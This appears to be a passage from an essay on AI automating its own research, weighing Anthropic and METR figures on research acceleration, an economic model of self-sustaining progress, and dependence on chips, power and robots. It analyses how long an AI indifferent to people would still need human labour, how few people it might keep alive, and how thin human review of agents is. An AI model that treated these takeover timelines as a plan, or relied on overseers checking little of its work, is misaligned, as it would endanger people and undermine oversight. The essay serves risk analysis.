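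These are Anthropic's own figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A count of tasks also doesn't measure their importance. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said outside reviewers had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

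The reviewers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration. People still direct the research, but The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

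The number is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

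Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model gave a much larger figure, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That isn't directly comparable with 1.9, which measures progress against a period when staff already had AI help. There is also reason to distrust the staff's estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing, and how hard it is for people to judge such things.

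People now direct the work but also slow it down. By Anthropic's own account, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much in the same session, which gives any company in a race a strong reason to stop requiring human input. People already check little of the agents' work. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, and that its monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

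OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, though this, like Anthropic's index, is a company's statement about itself. It would be unwise to assume that AI research will need people for decades.

### Whether the process could run by itself

Even if AIs did all the research, progress could keep slowing if the remaining discoveries became harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when progress would instead speed up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips.

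Their basic model follows *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. This changes the rate at which researchers find further improvements by *a* percent directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It also raises the AI's capabilities by *c* percent, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up the discoveries by *b* percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

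*a* + *bc* > 1

With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AIs become more useful in research and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. They find that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with the required factor of four. By this estimate, acceleration was not self-sustaining as of September 2026, though they stress that the data are very uncertain and that the return has been rising.

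Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI learned to improve the other stage.

The condition also holds the number of human researchers constant rather than reducing it to zero. AI progress could accelerate by itself while still depending on a few hundred people for ideas that no AI could supply. A return above 15% therefore wouldn't show that progress could continue without any people, which is the question that matters for human survival.

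### Chips and power

An AI that could do all its own research would still run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. Research uses a lot of both. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. They also cite a figure that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and warn that power and capital may limit this growth.

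Anthropic's published scenarios include one in which a shortage of energy or chips slows everything down. The company considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trend so far, according to The Decoder. That is weak evidence, because a bottleneck doesn't slow anything until supply runs short.

But an AI cut off from new chips could keep improving. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. An AI that continued this trend could do far more with the chips it already had. It might not be able to do so for long, since past algorithmic progress has relied on ever more computing power for experiments. Still, a shutdown of chip factories would threaten an AI much more slowly than a shutdown of power stations.

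### Hands

Measures of AI research are almost no help in predicting when robots could mine ore, build chip factories and repair power lines without people. Anthropic's index covers the company's own research and development, and METR measured the speed of that work. AIs may get better at research without getting better at physical work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that speed up algorithm design from the *broad* ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. An AI can test a new algorithm in minutes, but it has far less data on physical tasks such as fixing a leaking turbine.

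The Anthropic post that Conitzer cites gives examples of what would stay slow despite greater intelligence, such as learning the effects of taking a drug for decades or waiting for the next election. These are good reasons to expect hospitals and parliaments to change slowly. Such delays offer less protection against an AI that doesn't care about people, since it doesn't need drug trials or elections to build a factory.

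An AI may be able to survive without people before robots can do everything. If it has a large stock of machines, it needs people only until that stock would last long enough for it to build the rest of an industry by itself. Suppose 10% of its remaining computers fail each year and it can't replace them. If it needs half of the original number, it has less than seven years. If it needs only 1%, it has about 44. The time it has also depends on its source of electricity. A coal power station stops within months if nobody delivers coal, while solar panels commonly last for 25 years or more.

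How long it would take to build that industry depends mainly on how fast robots could multiply. Suppose robots can do the work of a million people and a complete supply chain needs the work of a billion, a gap of about ten doublings. That would take 30 years if the robot workforce doubled every three years, but only two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Any confident date therefore rests on a guess about the doubling time. Early doublings would also need human workers to make the parts that robots couldn't.

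An AI might be able to use human labour whether or not people wanted to help. Conitzer considers an arrangement in which AI does all the research and people only supply hardware and approve each step. He doubts that their approval would mean much, because even experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk. He also mentions the film *Contact*, in which humanity builds a device from alien plans without understanding what it does. People could likewise build the machines that make them unnecessary without understanding what those machines do.

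An AI would also need far fewer people long before it needed none. If robots took over 99.9% of a billion jobs, a million workers would remain. They would need food and doctors, and children to replace them, so the AI might keep several million of the world's eight billion people alive.

### What follows if people are needed for decades, or for years

If AIs depended on people for a long time, every argument that treats people as useful would be stronger. Butler's machines would still need human labour. Thompson's AI would still gain more by taxing people than by seizing their land, since the land would yield little without them, and Goldstein's AI would do worse in a war that destroyed its own workforce. Selection would keep favouring helpful AIs for as long as AIs couldn't do even a modest share of their own repairs. Salib's pause would be safer, because an AI that feared what people might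 build would still have to leave most people alive.

If AI needs people for only a few more years, all of these arguments apply only to the transition. After that, the remaining reasons to think people might survive would be those that don't depend on human labour: a slight concern for people, the possibility of aliens or simulators, and the hope that an intelligent AI would recognise that killing is wrong.

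The longer AIs need people, the more generations of AI there will be in which concern for people could be lost. Suppose AI research soon runs without people, but factories need them for another ten years, until robots can replace them. People would be more or less safe from extinction during that time. But at nine generations a year, about ninety generations of AI would pass before any of them could do without humans. For a slight concern for people to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the chance of losing it would have to be below about 1 in 850 per generation.

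Slow progress in robotics would therefore give AIs stronger practical reasons to keep people alive, but it would also allow more time for any inherited concern for people to disappear. If people still controlled training, they could use those years to test each new model and restore any concern it had lost.
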